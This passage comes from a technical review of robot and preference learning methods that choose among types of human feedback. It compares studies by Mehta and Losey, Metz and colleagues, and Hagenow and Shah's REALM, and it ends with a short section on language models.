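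In Mehta and Losey's method, the teacher rather than the learner chooses the type of feedback, and may give any type at any time. The default order is demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons. Mehta and Losey justify this order with DemPref's theorem, but the theorem assumes passive feedback. That assumption fits corrections poorly because a correction depends on what the robot has learned to do by then.

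In a first test, 15 simulated teachers gave a Franka arm six answers each on two tasks, carrying coffee close to a table and carrying it around a laptop. Two answers of each type (demonstrations, corrections and comparisons) led to lower regret than six of any one type or three each of any two (p < 0.05). Among the rest, corrections alone and demonstrations with corrections did best. Mehta and Losey think this is because the robot updated its reward after each correction, while the teacher gave all the demonstrations before the first update. Some of the difference between types may therefore come from how often the learner retrained. The test also counted a demonstration and a comparison as one answer each, regardless of how much effort each would take a person.

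#### Chosen comparisons against random ones

The active part of the method selects which comparison to show. Mehta and Losey tested it on 500 simulated people, whose rewards put random weights on three features: distance from a bowl, height above the table and distance from a ball. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. One version of the learner picked the comparisons by information gain across the ensemble and another picked them at random, both from the same stored set of 1,000 trajectories.

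The learner that chose its comparisons ended with significantly lower regret (p < 0.05), and both versions did better than one that stopped after the demonstration. This is decent evidence that disagreement among even three networks is useful for choosing among queries of one type. With 500 simulated people, though, even a small advantage would be statistically significant.

The same test shows when a network is worth using even though it gives up exact scores. DemPref, which learns weights on known features, did better than both network versions when it had all three features. When one was missing, DemPref got worse with each further comparison, because it interpreted answers about the missing feature as information about the other two. The networks, which were given no features, then ended up performing much better than DemPref.

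#### Fifteen people teaching by hand

Mehta and Losey also recruited 15 people to teach the arm, five for each of three tasks. Each person taught four learning methods, giving six answers per method. For the unified method, the six answers were two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The unified method had lower regret than two of the three other methods on every task, and lower regret than all three on the task of keeping the arm away from the person.

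Participants agreed that the method learned better than the competitors (p < 0.05). They did not rate it as significantly easier to teach, and there was no significant difference in how much they liked giving several types of feedback. Two competitors also made them wait longer, with sessions of more than 15 minutes instead of about 10. Because the methods learned in different ways, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from mixing feedback types. It suggests that people won't necessarily value variety for its own sake, so switching types has to be justified by what the learner learns.

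### Six types of feedback on ten tasks

Metz and colleagues compared more feedback types on more tasks, using only simulated teachers. Their ten tasks were moving six simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid), sweeping an object into a target with a robot arm, and three driving tasks. Each type of feedback covered either 10,000 segments of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long, or 10,000 clusters of similar situations. They trained a separate reward network on each type, then used each network's predicted rewards to train a new agent by trial and error.

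| Type | What the simulated teacher provided | How the network used it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | Predict the score |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | Give that segment more reward |
| Correction | An expert program's run from the same starting state | Give it more reward than the original segment |
| Demonstration | The same kind of expert run | Give it more reward than random behaviour |
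| Description | A score for a cluster of similar situations and actions | Predict the score |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two clusters | Give that cluster more reward |

In this study, Metz and colleagues generated each set of feedback in advance and left active querying to future work, so the learners never chose what to ask. The results can show which types of feedback are useful, but not whether a learner could have discovered this early enough to choose its questions accordingly.

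#### The best type changed with the task

With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations did better than either in Swimmer. Some feedback types matched the expert program in three environments. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse with a learned reward than with the true one. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the environments, although comparisons are the standard choice for training networks from human feedback.

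Descriptions succeeded in large part because the feedback was simulated. The program grouped up to 500,000 recorded steps into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster the average of its true rewards, so the network in effect received a detailed table of the reward function. A rating, by contrast, compresses up to 50 steps into one of ten scores. No person could fill in a table that detailed, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

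Corrections and demonstrations used the same expert runs, so their results differed because of what the network compared those runs with. How much the network can learn from a demonstration therefore depends partly on the alternatives the designer chooses. A learner that scores "a demonstration" as one fixed kind of evidence does not account for this.

When Metz and colleagues gave the networks smaller samples of the data, performance fell less with comparisons than with ratings or descriptions. A ranking of feedback types based on 10,000 answers may therefore be a poor guide for someone teaching a robot in an afternoon, since 10,000 comparisons at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours. The result for descriptions is less certain, because the program still formed the clusters from the full dataset before taking a sample.

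#### Adding noise

Metz and colleagues then added errors at levels from 0.1 to 3.0. They call this level $\beta$, but unlike with the rationality coefficient, a higher value means more mistakes. For ratings, a level of 0.5 means random shifts with a nominal spread of five points on the ten-point scale, cut off at either end.

As noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the agent's behaviour, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise stopped the network from giving too much weight to tiny differences between segments.

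Demonstrations also changed relatively little, but this is weak evidence about how a clumsy person's demonstrations would affect learning, because the program slightly altered the recorded states and actions of a good run instead of letting the expert act badly and reach worse states. Baur and colleagues simulated demonstrators who did act badly, and found that unreliable demonstrations did great damage when the learner trusted them. An equal noise level also doesn't mean equal accuracy across feedback types, just as an equal rationality coefficient doesn't.

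#### An accurate reward did not guarantee good behaviour

Across the environments, the correlation between a learned reward and the true reward poorly predicted how well the agent did. In Ant, a reward network could match the true reward closely on recorded behaviour and still train a poor agent. In Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance although the learned rewards, particularly those from demonstrations, correlated only weakly with the true ones.

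This makes it harder to avoid uninformative questions like the ones Callaghan's pizza learner asked, where the answers didn't affect the pizza it made. An agent trained by trial and error exploits whatever the network predicts, including its mistakes about behaviour no teacher has seen, so it is hard to tell beforehand which parts of the reward will affect what the agent does.

#### Combining the types

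Metz and colleagues also combined the six reward networks. Each contained four partly overlapping sub-networks, a less expensive version of an ensemble. One method averaged the six predictions. The other gave more influence to the types whose sub-networks agreed:

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i r_i/\sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward predicted from type $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the spread of its sub-networks' predictions. If descriptions predict 0.8 with a spread of 0.1 and corrections predict 0.2 with a spread of 0.3, the combined reward is 0.65.

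In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type and did much better than the average one. In Walker2d, it was no better than average, and sometimes worse. An earlier experiment on HalfCheetah, with four runs per condition and feedback on single steps, suggests that including a poor type is one possible reason. Corrections were the worst type in that experiment, and every pair without them did better than either of its members alone. Including corrections also lowered the results of larger combinations.

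So more types are not automatically better, and a learner could gain from dropping a bad one. The spread $\sigma_i$ isn't enough to determine which type to drop or which to request next. A wide spread for ratings could mean that a few more ratings would help a great deal, or that ratings will never resolve the uncertainty. Distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of how the networks would change after another answer. Information gain provides that estimate, but the weighted average doesn't.

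The changing rankings make it risky to fix the order of feedback types in advance. An order tuned on one task could start with the wrong type on the next, and an order based on large datasets could fail with small ones. But each network learned from a single batch of one type, so the study doesn't show which type should come first, or whether choosing adaptively would beat a sensible fixed order.

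### Choosing help by what a policy leaves uncertain

Hagenow and Shah's REALM uses no reward, so it avoids the problem of measuring uncertainty about one. It starts from a policy, a program that maps the robot's situation directly to actions. The policy is a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that can generate many different plausible continuations of a movement. The robot generates 50 continuations and measures how widely they spread using differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. It then estimates how much spread would remain after each kind of help.

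- With no help, all the original spread remains.
- For a choice between two options, the program sorts the continuations into two clusters and averages the spread inside them. This is much smaller than the original spread only if the robot faces two distinct paths.
- For a correction, the person controls the direction in which the continuations vary most, and the robot keeps its uncertainty in the others.
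- For teleoperation, in which the person steers the robot remotely, only the person's own imprecision remains.

The score rescales the remaining entropy $h_m$, averaged over the next few steps, and multiplies the result by a penalty factor $\lambda_m$:

$$V(m) = \lambda_m\,\frac{h_{\max} - h_m}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}$$

The fraction is 0 when the robot could do anything within its range and 1 when it is as certain as a person at the controls. The factors must decrease as the help requires more of the person. In the user study, they were 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for teleoperation.

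Suppose a robot's certainty, measured by the fraction, is 0.80 without help. The table compares a situation with two clear paths to one where the possible paths are spread out evenly.

| Help | Two clear paths: certainty, score | Even spread: certainty, score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.800 | 0.80, 0.800 |
| Choice of two | 0.95, 0.906 | 0.83, 0.792 |
| Correction | 0.90, 0.797 | 0.90, 0.797 |
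| Teleoperation | 1.00, 0.862 | 1.00, 0.862 |

The robot offers a choice in the first case and asks the person to take over in the second.

Teleoperation always scores 0.862, because REALM defines full certainty as the certainty teleoperation provides. The penalties therefore work as thresholds. The robot can act alone only if its certainty is at least 0.862. To be preferred to teleoperation, a choice must raise that certainty to about 0.904 and a correction must raise it to about 0.974. None of these numbers corresponds to measured time or effort. Hagenow and Shah tuned them by hand in fewer than ten rounds and found that each could vary over a range of at least 2% without changing the pattern of requests.

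#### Testing the choice

In simulation, the robot was a point following winding paths on a plane, and the researchers built a known kind of uncertainty into each stretch. REALM picked the right response in 86% of the steps that needed no help, 81% of those that needed a correction and 87% of those that needed teleoperation. It detected every fork before the robot reached it. Many of the errors came at the transitions between stretches, where the robot was already looking ahead to the next stretch.

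Ten people then helped a robot arm pick up a key-shaped piece, fit it into a slot and drop it into a red or blue bin. The robot had no camera, so it had no data on the piece's position or colour, or on the slot's orientation. Participants also used a simpler system, which asked for teleoperation whenever the robot was uncertain.

All ten participants completed the task with both systems. REALM took significantly less time and input, and seven preferred it. Workload and usability did not differ significantly, so people handled three kinds of request without much trouble. Those who preferred the simpler system liked having only one mode and more control.

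Hagenow and Shah counted each step of teleoperation as five units of input and each step of correction or each choice as one, which partly explains the reduction in input. The task also had one fixed place for each type of help: teleoperation suited the pick-up, a correction suited the slot and a choice suited the bins. A program that requested those three in that order could probably have done as well. The study shows that matching help to the situation works better than always handing over control, but it doesn't show that the match has to come from an entropy calculation.

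The person's answers guide the robot through the current task but don't change its policy, so the robot will need the same help next time unless someone retrains it. A policy can also be uncertain for harmless reasons. If its training data included two equally good ways around an obstacle, REALM may ask the person to pick one. A learner with a good reward function would score both paths equally and take either. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge these unnecessary requests and suggest letting people tell the robot when it didn't need to ask.

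### Language models

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model by choosing among ratings, comparisons, edits and written answers based on their value and the human effort they require. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), for example, chooses which responses to compare but not the type of feedback.

*GUIDE* (2026) describes a closer case, a dialogue system that uses a language model to learn what a person wants from a decision. The system can ask the person to compare two options, say which of two considerations matters more, or state a rule. It also accepts free text. Comparisons and free text update the same set of weighted guesses about the person's preferences, which is similar to Callaghan's particles. Rules handle preferences that can't be expressed by adjusting weights, such as a condition that applies only in some cases.

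*GUIDE* selects questions greedily, but can optionally look ahead and favour questions that allow a more informative follow-up. Free-text questions are the hardest to score for this purpose because the learner can't list every possible reply in advance, as it can with the two answers to a comparison. It would have to estimate an open question's value from a sample of simulated replies. Often the best reason to ask an open question is that the reply may mention something new, but the sample is most likely to miss those replies.
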